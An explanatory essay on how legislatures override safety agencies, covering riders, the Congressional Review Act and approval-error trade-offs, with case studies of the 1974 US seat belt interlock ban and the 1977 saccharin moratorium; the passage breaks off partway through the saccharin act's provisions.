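# When legislatures override safety agencies on new technology

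## How a legislature overrides a safety agency, and how to judge the result

A safety agency is a public body that a legislature has charged with setting or applying safety rules for a class of products or activities. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes the standards that new cars must meet, and the Federal Aviation Administration does similar work for aircraft. Most other countries have equivalent agencies. These agencies have only the powers that a legislature grants them, and lawyers call the grant delegation.

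A legislature can take back some or all of the power it has granted a safety agency. An override is a law that blocks, bypasses, postpones or removes the agency's power over a particular product or question but leaves its other powers in place. Legislators often pass one because the agency has banned something people want or is about to require something people dislike. Occasionally they pass one because they think the agency is too lenient.

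### Why legislators hand over safety decisions

*Delegating for Trust* (Stiglitz 2018) summarizes the standard account, in which legislatures delegate to agencies for their expertise. A legislature lacks the time and information to settle the questions that arise in a complex society, so it creates agencies that have both. This account is clearly right for much of what agencies do. About 1,500 administrative judges decide claims for US Social Security benefits, and no legislator could write a statute detailed enough to replace them. The same is true of drug applications, because each depends on the details of its own trials.

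Stiglitz, though, thinks expertise explains less about why legislatures delegate than people suppose. Congress could hire many more experts of its own, or have agencies advise while it voted on the rules itself. In 1933 it separated commercial from investment banking by statute; in 2010, facing a similar question, it left the line to regulators. Stiglitz thinks the reason for delegating is trust. Voters suspect that lobbyists have shaped the laws legislators write. Agencies, unlike legislatures, are bound by the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which normally requires them to publish a draft rule, take comments, give reasons and defend them in court. By delegating to an agency, legislators get a result the public is readier to believe and escape some suspicion themselves. This is mostly theory, and Stiglitz calls his own empirical assessment tentative. If he is right, an override has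 a drawback that injury counts won't capture, because it returns the decision to people whose motives the public doubts.

Governments may also delegate for strategic reasons. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) compared regulators across 17 countries and seven sectors and considered two such motives. A government can give up some control over policy to make its promises more believable, or, if it fears losing office, to make the policy harder for its successor to change.

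Legislators nevertheless keep the power to override an agency, because delegating means relying on somebody else's judgment. *Abdication or Delegation?* (McCubbins 1999) treats delegation as a principal-agent problem, like hiring a doctor. It goes wrong when the agency can act without asking first, wants something different from what the legislators want, and faces no effective check afterwards. The power to override is one such check, but it is hard to use. In the United States, a new law needs the approval of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, or enough votes in Congress to defeat a presidential veto. An agency that keeps any one of the three on its side can usually keep its policy.

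Agencies know that legislatures can override them and scale back their plans to avoid it, so enacted overrides are a poor measure of legislators' influence. They are also an unrepresentative sample, because they happen only when an agency misjudges the politics or goes ahead anyway, and enough legislators care to act.

### The forms an override can take

The most direct way for a legislature to override an agency is to forbid it to issue or keep a particular rule. Congress did this in 1974 to a rule that had led carmakers to install seat belt interlocks, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. A broadly worded ban can also prevent the agency from adopting a better version of the same idea.

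Legislators can also leave an agency's power in place but delay its use. A moratorium is a period in which the law forbids an agency to make or enforce a certain kind of rule. It commonly has a sunset, a date on which it ends unless the legislature renews it. In the United States, a moratorium has delayed passenger safety rules for private spaceflight since 2004.

Third, a legislature can create a way around approval. The agency still judges applications, but a seller or patient who meets the law's conditions no longer needs its permission. American right-to-try laws do this for seriously ill patients who want unapproved drugs, and lawmakers in Italy and Brazil did it for individual unproven treatments.

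A legislature can take a milder course by expanding exemptions. An exemption is an agency's formal permission for a named applicant to depart from a safety standard (a binding technical requirement that a product must meet before sale or use), usually for a limited time or number of units. Legislators can widen the grounds for granting one or raise the exemption cap, the legal limit on how many units one maker may sell under it. Bills on self-driving cars have repeatedly tried to raise that cap. The agency still examines each applicant, so it keeps some control over which vehicles reach the road.

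Removing a product from the agency's authority goes much further. Congress did this in 2016 for several kinds of medical software. The agency then cannot review the product before sale or, unless the law lets it regain authority, regulate it afterward.

A deadline takes away only the agency's choice of when to act. In 2012 Congress set a date for aviation regulators to open the national airspace to civil drones, which pushed them towards permission. A deadline can also push towards restriction. *Congressional Influence on Rulemaking and Regulation Through Appropriations Restrictions* (Copeland, 2008), a Congressional Research Service report, describes a law that gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to propose a rule on sales of ammonium nitrate, an ingredient of explosives, and a year to finish it. A deadline is the weakest of these forms of override because the agency still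 writes the rule, but a short one can limit how much evidence the agency has time to gather.

### Instruments that reach any agency

Congress has three further tools that it can use against almost any agency decision, whatever the product or industry. They are much of the reason American overrides are so varied.

The oldest method is the power over money. A spending rider is a clause in an annual appropriations law that forbids an agency to spend any of its funds on a stated purpose, such as finishing a rule. Riders pass easily because Congress has to pass the spending laws and a president hesitates to veto one over a single clause. MacDonald (2013), in *Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making*, found 105 separate riders blocking regulations between 1989 and 2009. A rider lapses at the end of the funding year unless Congress renews it. The median rider lasted two years, but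 the average was nearly five because a few lasted decades. When a rider began under divided government and one party then took both Congress and the presidency, MacDonald estimated that Congress was 40 to 72 percent more likely to drop it.

A rider can do more than block an agency's action. In 2001 President George W. Bush's administration prepared to let Mexican trucking companies apply to carry goods throughout the United States, as a trade agreement required. The House voted to forbid any spending on the applications. After a veto threat, the two sides agreed to drop the rider, and the spending law instead provided $140 million for inspection stations and set safety conditions that the trucks had to meet. MacDonald interprets the rider as a bargaining chip, and in this case the legislators were bargaining for more safety than the administration had planned.

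Other riders stop an agency from considering a technology at all. The House bill to fund the FDA for fiscal year 2027, which passed on June 4, 2026, forbids the agency to spend money even on receiving an application for research in which scientists give a human embryo heritable genetic changes (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, 2026). In 2019, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research*, Representative Nita Lowey objected that the clause denied every application regardless of its merit. Sanford Bishop, who had first taken it out of the bill, came to accept it as a safeguard until the responsible committees could act. The clause was still in the bill seven years later, so a stopgap that Congress must renew every year can evidently last a long time when nobody wants to write a permanent law.

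Copeland points out that a rider banning spending may also restrict an agency less than its wording suggests if the agency has its own income from fees or leaves enforcement to the states.

The legislative veto was quicker than any of this. Congress would grant a power but reserve the right, for itself or just one of its chambers, to cancel particular uses of it by resolution, without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a clause in immigration law that let a single chamber reverse an executive branch decision. The justices ruled by seven votes to two that such a veto is an act of legislation and so has to pass both chambers and go to the president. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that modern government needs more flexibility. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but was uneasy about the breadth of the ruling, because Congress had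 put such vetoes into "literally hundreds" of statutes since the 1930s. McCubbins noted in 1999 that Congress was still using them. But they were no longer legally binding, so an agency backed by one chamber or the president was safer than before.

In 1996 Congress passed the Congressional Review Act, a substitute that complies with the ruling. An agency must send each new rule to both chambers before it takes effect. Congress then has roughly 60 days of session to pass a resolution of disapproval. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, because debate is limited to ten hours, and it needs only a simple majority. Nobody may amend it, so Congress must reject the whole rule or leave it alone. If the president signs the resolution, the law treats the rule as though it had never taken effect. The agency may not reissue the rule "in substantially the same form", or issue a new one that is substantially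 the same, unless a later law specifically authorizes it.

Congress hardly used the act for its first twenty years, because presidents rarely agree to overturn a rule from their own administration. By Copeland's count, agencies had submitted almost 48,000 final rules by April 2008, and Congress had overturned one, a workplace standard on ergonomics. Congress uses the act mainly after the White House changes hands, when a new Congress gets a fresh period to review rules from the last months of the old one. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026), counts 43 rules overturned in all, 16 of them in the Congress of 2017–2018 and 23 in that of 2025–2026.

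Congress has also recently applied the act more broadly. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) describes how Congress disapproved three federal permissions that let California set its own, stricter vehicle emission standards. Congress did this even though the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency whose opinion it had relied on in such matters, had concluded that the permissions were not rules, and the Senate's own adviser on procedure had agreed. If that precedent holds, a safety agency's one-off approval or permission may be as open to disapproval as a general rule.

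The scope of the bar on "substantially the same" rules is unclear because the act does not define the phrase. A court first tested it in August 2025. In 2017 Congress had disapproved a set of privacy rules for telecommunications companies, including one on telling customers about data breaches. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission issued a rule on breach notices alone. Two of the three judges on a federal appeals court compared the old and new rules as a whole and found them different. The dissenting judge compared only the matching parts, found the changes trivial, and warned that agencies could now get around Congress with small edits. Hart-Curran adds that the commission has since begun to reconsider the 2024 rule, so the decision may not survive. A cautious agency will therefore avoid a wider range of rules after a disapproval than the act may require.

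### Other ways in which a safety rule can fall

A legislative override binds the agency, regardless of what its leaders or the president think, until the legislature passes another law or the override expires. Courts, presidents and the agencies themselves also undo safety rules, but these actions are not overrides. A court usually strikes down a rule because the agency exceeded its statute or reasoned badly, and the agency can often try again with better reasons. A president can issue an executive order or appoint people with other priorities, but the next president can reverse both. An agency that changes its mind has to repeat the rule-making procedure, and may later change back.

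A legislative override can also be the agency's own reversal. In February 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency, under a new president, sent its own earlier approvals for California to Congress. The agency had in effect changed its position and was using Congress's power to make the change harder for a later administration to reverse.

### The argument over overrides

The democratic case for overrides rests partly on the fact that nobody elected the agency. How much risk a dying patient may take, or how much annoyance a driver should put up with, is only partly a technical question, and elected legislators have a better claim than agency officials to decide the rest. Agencies are also not always disinterested. McCubbins reports the political scientist Theodore Lowi's view that policy can end up as a three-way bargain among specialized officials, a few interested legislators and organized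 groups. A vote of the whole legislature can overturn such a bargain.

Another argument concerns officials' incentives, and FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from a free-market foundation, makes it bluntly. When the FDA approves a bad drug, some of the victims can be identified, and newspapers write about them. When it delays a good one, people die without anyone connecting their deaths to the agency, which the piece calls an "invisible graveyard". On this argument, officials who fear blame will tend to delay approvals, and outside pressure corrects that tendency.

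The incentive is plausible, but it doesn't show that the FDA is in fact too cautious, and the paper that the piece praises found that the answer depends on the disease. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) compared the conventional limit of a 2.5 percent risk that a trial passes an ineffective treatment with the risk that would be best given how much harm each disease does. For pancreatic cancer, which is terminal and had no existing therapy, the best risk was 27.9 percent, so the usual rule is far too strict. For prostate cancer, the usual rule was too loose. These results are good support for relaxing approval where patients are dying and have no alternative, but not for relaxing it across the board.

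Critics of overrides worry first about who gets legislators' attention. Members of Congress seldom go looking for agency mistakes. McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared Congress's usual method to a fire alarm, in which members wait until somebody complains, then step in and take credit for the repair. This is efficient, but it favors people who know they have something at stake. A company that wants to sell a product knows this, and so does a patient who has heard of the treatment. The people whom an unsafe product will injure next year don't know who they are, so they don't complain. Legislators therefore hear most from people who are still waiting for a product and can overlook its future victims, while agencies hear most from the victims of products already on sale and can overlook the people in the invisible graveyard. A single moving story can also decide a vote, though it should not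 decide a scientific review.

A legislature may also vote on a safety question without commissioning evidence, answering objections or giving reasons. The problem is worst with riders. In *Regulation of Government Agencies Through Limitation Riders*, Devins (1987) argued that the appropriations process keeps Congress from considering policy fully, though he accepted that riders are sometimes necessary. Organized interests can influence agencies too, through public comments. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Balla (1998) studied how officials handled comments on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, pays to doctors. The officials responded more to the doctors who stood to lose than to those the reform was meant to help. But comment periods leave a record of who asked for what, and courts can demand reasons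 from agencies.

### The two errors of approval

Most of this dispute is about how to trade off two mistakes an agency can make when it reviews products. It can approve something dangerous or useless, which statisticians call a Type I error, or it can reject or delay something good, which they call a Type II error.

*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) gives well-known examples of approving a harmful drug and delaying a useful one. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial showed twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA epidemiologist attributed between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths to its use in place of similar drugs. Critics of the FDA blame the late arrival of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, for more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call that figure plausible but note that it did not come from a rigorous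 statistical method and that nobody seems to have replicated it. Deaths from delay are generally harder to count because they look like ordinary deaths from the disease.

A hypothetical example compares the two errors. Suppose a heart monitor would save 500 lives a year, and the agency's review keeps it off the market for two years. The delay leads to 1,000 deaths that the monitor would have prevented. Suppose also that a diet pill kills 300 people a year, and that once on sale it stays there for four years before anyone proves the connection. If the pill reaches the market, it kills 1,200 people. Now suppose the legislature abolishes the review for both products.

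It is tempting to set 1,200 against 1,000 and call the override a mistake. That would be right only if the agency was certain to catch the pill. Had the review missed it, those 1,200 people would have died anyway, and the override cannot take the blame for them. What counts is the chance that the review would have worked:

| Chance that the review would have caught the pill | Expected deaths from skipping it | Lives saved by the earlier monitor | Net effect of the override |
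|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 300 | 1,000 | 700 saved |
| 50% | 600 | 1,000 | 400 saved |
| 83% | 1,000 | 1,000 | about even |
| 100% | 1,200 | 1,000 | 200 lost |

The break-even point is 1,000 divided by 1,200, or about 83 percent, but it is sensitive to the assumptions. If doctors spot the pill's effects after two years instead of four, the pill kills 600 people, and the override comes out ahead even against a perfect agency. If detection still takes four years but two such pills come forward for every good monitor, break-even falls to about 42 percent. So two people with the same values may disagree about the override because one of them thinks the agency's review seldom catches anything or that harm shows up quickly after sale.

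An agency that rejects few products may still be keeping many bad ones off the market. Carpenter and Ting's main point is that companies decide what to submit with the agency's likely answer in mind. In their model, the regulator cannot screen out products that fall just short of its standard, but it can discourage companies from submitting the worst ones. If a legislature abolishes the review, drugs that no company would have submitted go on sale. Estimates of an override's effect based on the applications the agency received will therefore tend to make the override look safer than it is.

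### Four questions to ask of an override

The arithmetic above needs numbers that real cases rarely supply in full. Four questions get at as much of it as the evidence allows.

1. Did anyone use the override? A law can pass with great ceremony and change little, because the companies prefer the ordinary route or because the agency was already granting most requests. A law that nobody uses has neither saved nor killed many people, whatever its supporters and opponents predicted.

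2. What happened to safety and to access, compared with the counterfactual? The counterfactual is what would probably have happened without the override. Figures from before and after do not settle it, since the agency might have relented, a court might have stepped in, or the product might have failed by itself.

3. What information did the public gain or lose? A review forces a maker to produce evidence, and a maker who can sell without evidence has less reason to run a trial. Wider use can also teach people things that no trial would have, provided someone is counting the results.

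4. What could the agency do afterwards? It may still be able to recall the product, write a narrower rule or wait for a sunset, or it may have lost the subject for good. The answer decides how much a mistaken override costs, because it determines how long the mistake lasts.

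## The seat belt interlock, United States, 1974

In August 1973 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) introduced a rule that kept most new American cars from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Congress banned the requirement fourteen months later. Researchers counted belt use before the rule, while it was in force and after it ended, so there is better evidence about this override than about most.

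### An interim device

Cars had come with seat belts since the 1960s, but few people wore them. *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975), a survey for NHTSA, reported that before the 1972 models only about a fifth of occupants used the lap belts available to them, and one in twenty used the shoulder belts. It estimated that belts could have prevented 10,000 to 15,000 of the 57,000 road deaths in 1972.

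NHTSA preferred passive restraints, such as airbags and belts that close by themselves, which protect people without their having to do anything. The carmakers lobbied President Richard Nixon against the idea and sued. In December 1972 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had not specified its crash-test dummy precisely enough for a fair test, which delayed passive restraints again.

Meanwhile, the agency had been trying reminders. From January 1972, cars without passive restraints had to have a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted. Drivers soon learned to avoid the warning by leaving the belt buckled behind the seat or tying a knot in it so that it could not rewind.

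The interlock dealt with both tricks by checking the order of events. The driver had to sit down, then pull out or buckle the belt, then turn the key. If the belt was already out when the driver sat down, the engine would not start. The front passenger's seat worked the same way. The 1974 cars also had a new one-piece lap and shoulder belt on a reel that let the wearer lean forward but locked in a crash. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reported that Chrysler's chief safety engineer called the interlock a reminder and not a "compeller", because a driver could still buckle the belt and sit on it.

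The interlock was formally optional. Carter's *FMVSR Interpretation* (1971), an agency letter, described a proposal to let carmakers install it instead of passive restraints from August 1973 to August 1975. General Motors planned up to 100,000 cars with airbags, but the interlock was the only practical choice for nearly every other new car. Several manufacturers petitioned NHTSA to drop the interlock, and the agency refused in April 1973.

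### What the agency knew beforehand

An early NHTSA trial had recorded 95 percent belt use among government employees driving government cars, but there was little evidence about ordinary drivers. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review of the episode, found only one NHTSA-funded study from before the rule that compared interlocks with reminders.

In *Effectiveness of Safety Belt Warning and Interlock Systems*, Cohen and Brown (1973) tested four setups in turn on rental cars in Fayetteville, North Carolina. A counter in the trunk recorded each engine start and each time someone pulled out the belt. Renters used the belt on 23 percent of trips in cars with no device, 51 percent with the 1972 buzzer, 49 percent with the new belt and a buzzer that checked the order of events, and 56 percent with the interlock added. The differences among the last three figures were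 not statistically significant, and the interlock group had only 94 drivers. The study showed that reminders helped, but it gave little reason to think that preventing the engine from starting would help much more.

The new belt itself seemed to increase use. Under 10 percent of drivers with the old detachable shoulder belt said they wore it on more than half their trips, compared with 65 percent of those with the new belt but no interlock and 80 percent of those with both.

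Nearly a third of the renters in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. Another 19 percent of the interlock group said they would modify it. Cohen and Brown published these figures the same month NHTSA rejected the manufacturers' petitions.

### The backlash and the 1974 act

The public was furious. Jerry Mashaw, a Yale law professor quoted by Roos (2020) in *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire*, says that Congress received more letters about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", the night in October 1973 when Nixon had the Watergate prosecutor fired.

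Many people resented being forced to buckle up, and the device also worked badly. When Westefeld and Phillips interviewed 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars, 19 percent reported a malfunction, most often that the car would not start even with the belt fastened. About half of those drivers were still driving with the fault uncorrected. Fifty-nine percent had an unfavorable impression of the interlock and 36 percent a favorable one.

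Congress put the interlock ban into a safety bill that already had wide support. The bill had begun as a measure to make manufacturers repair safety defects free of charge, and it also ordered new standards for school buses. Section 109 of the Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974, enacted on October 27, provided that no safety standard could require, or accept as a way to comply, an interlock or any buzzer that could sound beyond the first eight seconds after the driver turned the key. To require anything other than belts, such as airbags, NHTSA would have to send the rule to Congress, and the two chambers together could cancel it within 60 days of session. The act also barred dealers and repair shops from disabling safety equipment other than interlocks and buzzers.

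Officials disliked section 109 but did not think it justified a presidential veto. In a letter in the White House's file on the bill, *Enrolled Bill S. 355* (1974), the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opposed the section but accepted the bill for its other safety provisions. The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, called the section "the most favorable compromise that was attainable". It doubted that the congressional veto was constitutional, but preferred it to an earlier version that would have let one chamber act alone. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), President Gerald Ford called the interlock an "unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual" and urged everyone to wear seat belts.

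NHTSA deleted the interlock requirement on October 29, two days after enactment. Starting in February 1975, the agency instead required a light and a chime that lasted four to eight seconds.

### Belt use with and without the interlock

Two teams measured belt use on the road or at airports after the 1974 cars went on sale. Leon Robertson of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety posted observers at 138 sites in six areas, from Los Angeles to the New Jersey suburbs; the Transportation Research Board summarizes his results. Westefeld and Phillips ran a larger survey in 19 cities, checking license plates against state records to confirm each car's model year. They also studied rental cars in Phoenix in 1975 to test the chime that had replaced the interlock.

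| Where and when | What the researchers counted | No device | Reminder | Interlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental cars, Fayetteville, 1972–73 | Trips on which the driver pulled out the belt | 23% | 49–51% | 56% |
| Streets, 138 sites, published 1975 | Drivers wearing any belt | 23% | 25–28% | 59% |
| Streets, 19 cities, 1974 | Drivers and front passengers wearing any belt | 16% (1966–71 cars) | 28% | 67% |
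| Rental cars, Phoenix, 1975 | Front-seat occupants wearing both belts | 12.8% | 13.1% (the new chime) | not tested |

The figures in each column come from different studies, so they are not directly comparable. The Fayetteville counter recorded whether the belt had been pulled out, not whether it was worn on the road. The Phoenix figures leave out people who wore only a lap belt. Rental customers, mostly men on business trips, had less reason to disable a device in a car they would return in a few days, while private owners had months to learn how. That probably explains why the buzzer looked so effective in Fayetteville and had almost no effect in Robertson's street counts. The cars compared in the street surveys also differed in more than the interlock, since the 1974 models had the new one-piece belt.

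Even with those cautions, the gap in belt use between 1973 and 1974 cars is too large to be explained by survey methods. Two surveys in different cities found that use roughly doubled.

It did not stay that high. Westefeld and Phillips (1976), in *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey*, tracked the same model years for seventeen months:

| Wearing any belt | February 1974 | October 1974 | June 1975 |
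|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 cars (interlock) | 76% | 51% | 43% |
| 1973 cars (buzzer) | 27% | 28% | 20% |

Three-quarters of the fall in belt use in the 1974 cars had happened by October 1974, the month Congress acted, so the ban cannot have caused most of it. Owners had been disabling or bypassing the interlock themselves. In the earlier survey, a third of the drivers interviewed said somebody had disconnected it, usually by unplugging the seat sensor, and another 13 percent said they got around it, for instance by buckling the belt behind their backs.

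### Was Congress right?

One view is that Congress got rid of a device that worked. At the last count, in June 1975, people in 1974 cars were still twice as likely to wear a belt as people in 1973 cars, even though many interlocks no longer worked. The opposing view is that NHTSA had put a poorly tested device into millions of cars, that owners were already disabling it, and that Congress only ended an experiment that was failing on its own.

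The number of lives the interlock might have saved can only be estimated roughly. If universal belt use would have saved 10,000 to 15,000 people a year when about 20 percent were wearing belts, each percentage point was worth about 125 to 190 lives. In June 1975, belt use was 23 points higher in interlock cars than in 1973 cars. In 1977, *Automotive Fleet*'s "Seat Belt Usage Down" reported NHTSA observations of about 54,000 drivers, in which 29.2 percent of those in 1974 cars wore belts, against 19.8 percent in new cars, a gap of about nine points. Depending on which gap would have lasted, the interlock might have saved between about 1,200 and 4,300 people a year once every car had one, which would have taken a decade or more. An opinion column in The Detroit Bureau blames the loss of the interlock for 175,000 deaths over 35 years. That is 5,000 a year from the first day, which is too high.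 It also leaves out the state belt laws of the 1980s, which got many of the same people to buckle up.

The true figure could be even lower. Crash investigators found little difference in severe injuries between 1973 and 1974 cars, although they had not adjusted for differences between the crashes. The interlock option was also due to end in August 1975, though NHTSA might have extended it because passive restraints were far from ready.

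Congress's ban on long buzzers is harder to defend than its ban on interlocks. For a few months after the act, manufacturers sold 1975 cars with the starter interlock disconnected but the continuous light and buzzer and the sequence check still working. Westefeld and Phillips found that 70 percent of the owners of those cars said they wore a belt, compared with 50 percent of owners whose cars came with the full interlock and 33 percent of those with the new short chime. After about ten months, 80 percent of the continuous buzzers were still intact, against 52 percent of the interlocks. Many owners who got rid of the interlock lost every other warning with it, and 36 percent of the cars delivered with an interlock had no working reminder at all. The buyers were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the 20-point difference may exaggerate the buzzer's advantage, but the milder device seems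 to have done at least as well as the interlock people hated.

NHTSA then did less than the law still allowed. *Effectiveness of Various Safety Belt Warning Systems* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1976) reported a test of six reminder systems in Phoenix rental cars. The new chime made no real difference. A light that stayed on until the driver buckled, combined with the sequence check and a buzzer of under eight seconds, raised use of both belts from 12.8 to 21.6 percent. The 1974 act allowed this combination. In 2004 the four-to-eight-second chime was still the federal standard, and the Transportation Research Board could find no empirical justification for it. The board described NHTSA and the carmakers as still wary, after nearly thirty years, of technology that drivers might find intrusive.

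### Airbags, belt laws and recalls

NHTSA issued a new passive restraint rule in 1977, and Congress did not use its power to cancel it. The Reagan administration rescinded the rule in 1981, before it took effect, and insurance companies sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily. NHTSA had reasoned that carmakers would comply by fitting automatic belts that owners would detach, but it had never considered requiring airbags instead. One day earlier, in *Chadha*, the Court had struck down legislative vetoes, which ended the veto power over passive restraints that Congress had given itself in 1974.

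In 1984 Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Dole issued another rule, which phased in passive restraints from the 1987 models. The requirement could lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate belt laws by April 1989, so the carmakers lobbied state legislatures hard for those laws. The states missed the target, partly because many of the laws had low fines or let police ticket only drivers stopped for something else. The country therefore ended up with both airbags and belt laws. According to the Transportation Research Board, state belt laws covered 93 percent of Americans by 1992, and belt use had reached 75 percent by the time of its review. A fine for driving unbelted is arguably a bigger intrusion than a car that won't start, but state legislators imposed it, and it didn't change how the car worked.

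In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argue that NHTSA largely retreated from writing safety standards to ordering recalls. Congress had created the agency in 1966 to make manufacturers build safer cars, but by the 1980s it mostly corrected defects in cars already sold. Mashaw and Harfst put much of the blame on the courts, which demanded detailed justification for new standards but readily upheld recalls, because judges were familiar with the idea of a defective product. Congress also pushed the agency toward recalls with the 1974 act, which punished it for an ambitious standard and strengthened its recall powers. Mashaw and Harfst think the shift was bad for safety, because defects cause only a small share of crashes.

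The interlock alone cannot explain the retreat. The appeals court ruling on the crash-test dummy came first, and the Justice Department later wrote that nearly fifteen years of analysis, rule-making and litigation had preceded the 1984 rule.

Congress eased the ban in 2012. The old wording, which CustomsMobile reprints, said that a standard could neither require an interlock nor allow a carmaker to comply by using one. The amended law only forbids NHTSA to require an interlock, and it drops the limit on buzzers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has since tested a gentler version that locks the gearshift instead of the starter. According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, the participants were 32 Maryland drivers who had recently been ticketed for not wearing a belt. The gearshift lock got more of them to buckle up than a strong reminder did,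 but a small sample of volunteers is weak evidence of how the public would react. In January 2025, half a century after Congress outlawed such a requirement, NHTSA issued a rule requiring a front-seat warning that lasts until the belt is fastened.

### The impaired-driving mandate of 2021

Congress has since ordered a device that could also keep a car from moving. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 directed NHTSA to require technology in new passenger cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The deadline for a final rule was November 2024, though the law allowed extensions if the technology was not ready. NHTSA published an advance notice in January 2024, mostly asking for information, and missed the deadline.

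Opponents call the technology a "kill switch". In November 2023 the House voted 229 to 201 against an amendment from Representative Thomas Massie that would have barred NHTSA from spending money on the mandate. Another attempt failed in January 2026.

This time NHTSA would be carrying out an explicit instruction from Congress, so a backlash would fall on legislators as well as the agency. But the engineering problem is harder, because an impairment detector has to assess the driver's condition. The interlock only had to detect whether someone had pulled out a belt, and a fifth of owners still reported a fault. Each time a detector wrongly stops a sober person, it will prompt the complaint drivers made most often about the interlock in 1974.

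## The saccharin ban, United States, 1977

In March 1977 the FDA announced that it would ban saccharin, the only artificial sweetener then on sale in the United States. Congress suspended the ban eight months later and kept renewing the suspension until the agency dropped the idea. Saccharin was not a new technology, since chemists had discovered it in 1879 and people had used it since about 1900. But the case clearly shows how later science can move toward the lawmakers' side. By 2000 government scientists had concluded that the rat tumors that had prompted the ban arose in a way that doesn't apply to people.

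### The Delaney clause

In 1958 Congress amended the food laws so that companies could use only additives that were safe. Under the Delaney clause, named for the congressman who introduced it, no additive is safe "if it is found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". A finding in rats is enough, and the FDA may not consider how small the risk is or what good the additive does.

Most other laws on cancer-causing substances left more room for judgment. In April 1977 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned tris, a flame retardant, from children's clothing after it caused cancer in rodents. The commission weighed the cost of a ban and the availability of substitutes, and it did not extend the ban to adult clothing. The comparison comes from *Cancer Testing Technology and Saccharin* (1977), a report Congress commissioned during the dispute from its own research office, the Office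 of Technology Assessment.

The FDA had banned cyclamate, the other common sweetener, in 1969, also over concerns about cancer. Early results from rat experiments raised doubts about saccharin's safety, and in 1972 the agency took it off the list of substances "generally recognized as safe" and allowed it only under an interim rule. The National Academy of Sciences reported in 1974 that the tumors might have come from impurities, so the FDA waited for a Canadian experiment that would settle whether saccharin itself was the cause.

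### What the rats showed

The Canadian researchers fed one group of 100 rats a diet containing 5 percent purified saccharin and gave another 100 ordinary food. They tested the main suspected impurity separately. The rats mated, and their offspring ate the same diet, so the second generation took in saccharin from conception until death. The impurity caused no cancer. Saccharin did, mostly in males, and two earlier American experiments that also covered two generations had pointed the same way:

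| Experiment | Saccharin in diet | Males with bladder tumors, fed saccharin | Males with bladder tumors, ordinary diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1977, parents | 5% | 7 of 38 | 1 of 36 |
| Canada, 1977, offspring | 5% | 12 of 45 | 0 of 42 |
| FDA, 1973, offspring | 7.5% | 7 of 23 | 1 of 25 |
| Wisconsin, 1970s, offspring | 5% | 8 of 15 | 0 of 10 |

Critics pointed out that a person would have to drink 800 diet sodas a day to match the rats' dose. The Office of Technology Assessment defended the use of high doses. About 9 percent of the Canadian rats on saccharin developed tumors. If risk is proportional to dose, a tenth of the saccharin would have caused tumors in 0.9 percent, or fewer than one rat in a group of 100. Researchers who can test only a few hundred animals therefore have to use high doses. Many food additives had passed similar tests, so not everything causes cancer at such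 doses.

The rat experiments showed that saccharin could cause cancer but gave little indication of how many people it would harm. Saccharin was among the weakest carcinogens ever detected in rats. Published estimates of the extra cancer cases if all 200 million or so Americans drank one can of diet soda a day ranged from 15 to 15,000 a year, depending on the mathematical model and on how the analyst converted rat doses into human ones. Studies of people conflicted. A Canadian team that interviewed 632 bladder cancer patients found that men who had used artificial sweeteners had 1.6 times the usual risk, but women had no increase. A smaller American study found no link.

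The FDA did not claim to know the risk to people, and the Delaney clause didn't require it to. In April Commissioner Donald Kennedy proposed removing saccharin from food, drink, toothpaste, mouthwash and lipstick. Companies could still sell it by itself as an over-the-counter drug if they proved that it improved health, which nobody had tested. Some supporters of the ban thought the Delaney clause made no difference, because the general rule against additives of unproven safety would have led to the same result. Canada announced its own ban on the same day as the FDA.

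### A moratorium with conditions

*Regulating Carcinogens in Food* (Merrill, 1978) describes the public reaction as "incredulity". Diabetics and dieters were about to lose the only sugar substitute they could buy. In September the Senate voted 87 to 7 to delay the ban, and in October the House voted 375 to 23 for a delay. *Health Officials Respond To Vote on Saccharin Ban* (Glass, 1977) quotes a health policy official who attributed the House vote largely to pressure from constituents. The official thought the FDA was probably right but didn't oppose the delay, because "time is on the side of rational thought on this issue".

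President Jimmy Carter signed the bill on November 23. The U.S. Congress' *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977) had three main parts:

- For 18 months, the FDA could not restrict saccharin "solely on the basis of" studies of its toxicity that the government already had. If a new study had shown a serious danger, the agency could still have acted.
- Every food containing saccharin had to carry a label that began "Use of this product may be hazardous to your health" and said that saccharin had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Shops had to display a similar notice. The government could change or drop both requirements as knowledge advanced.
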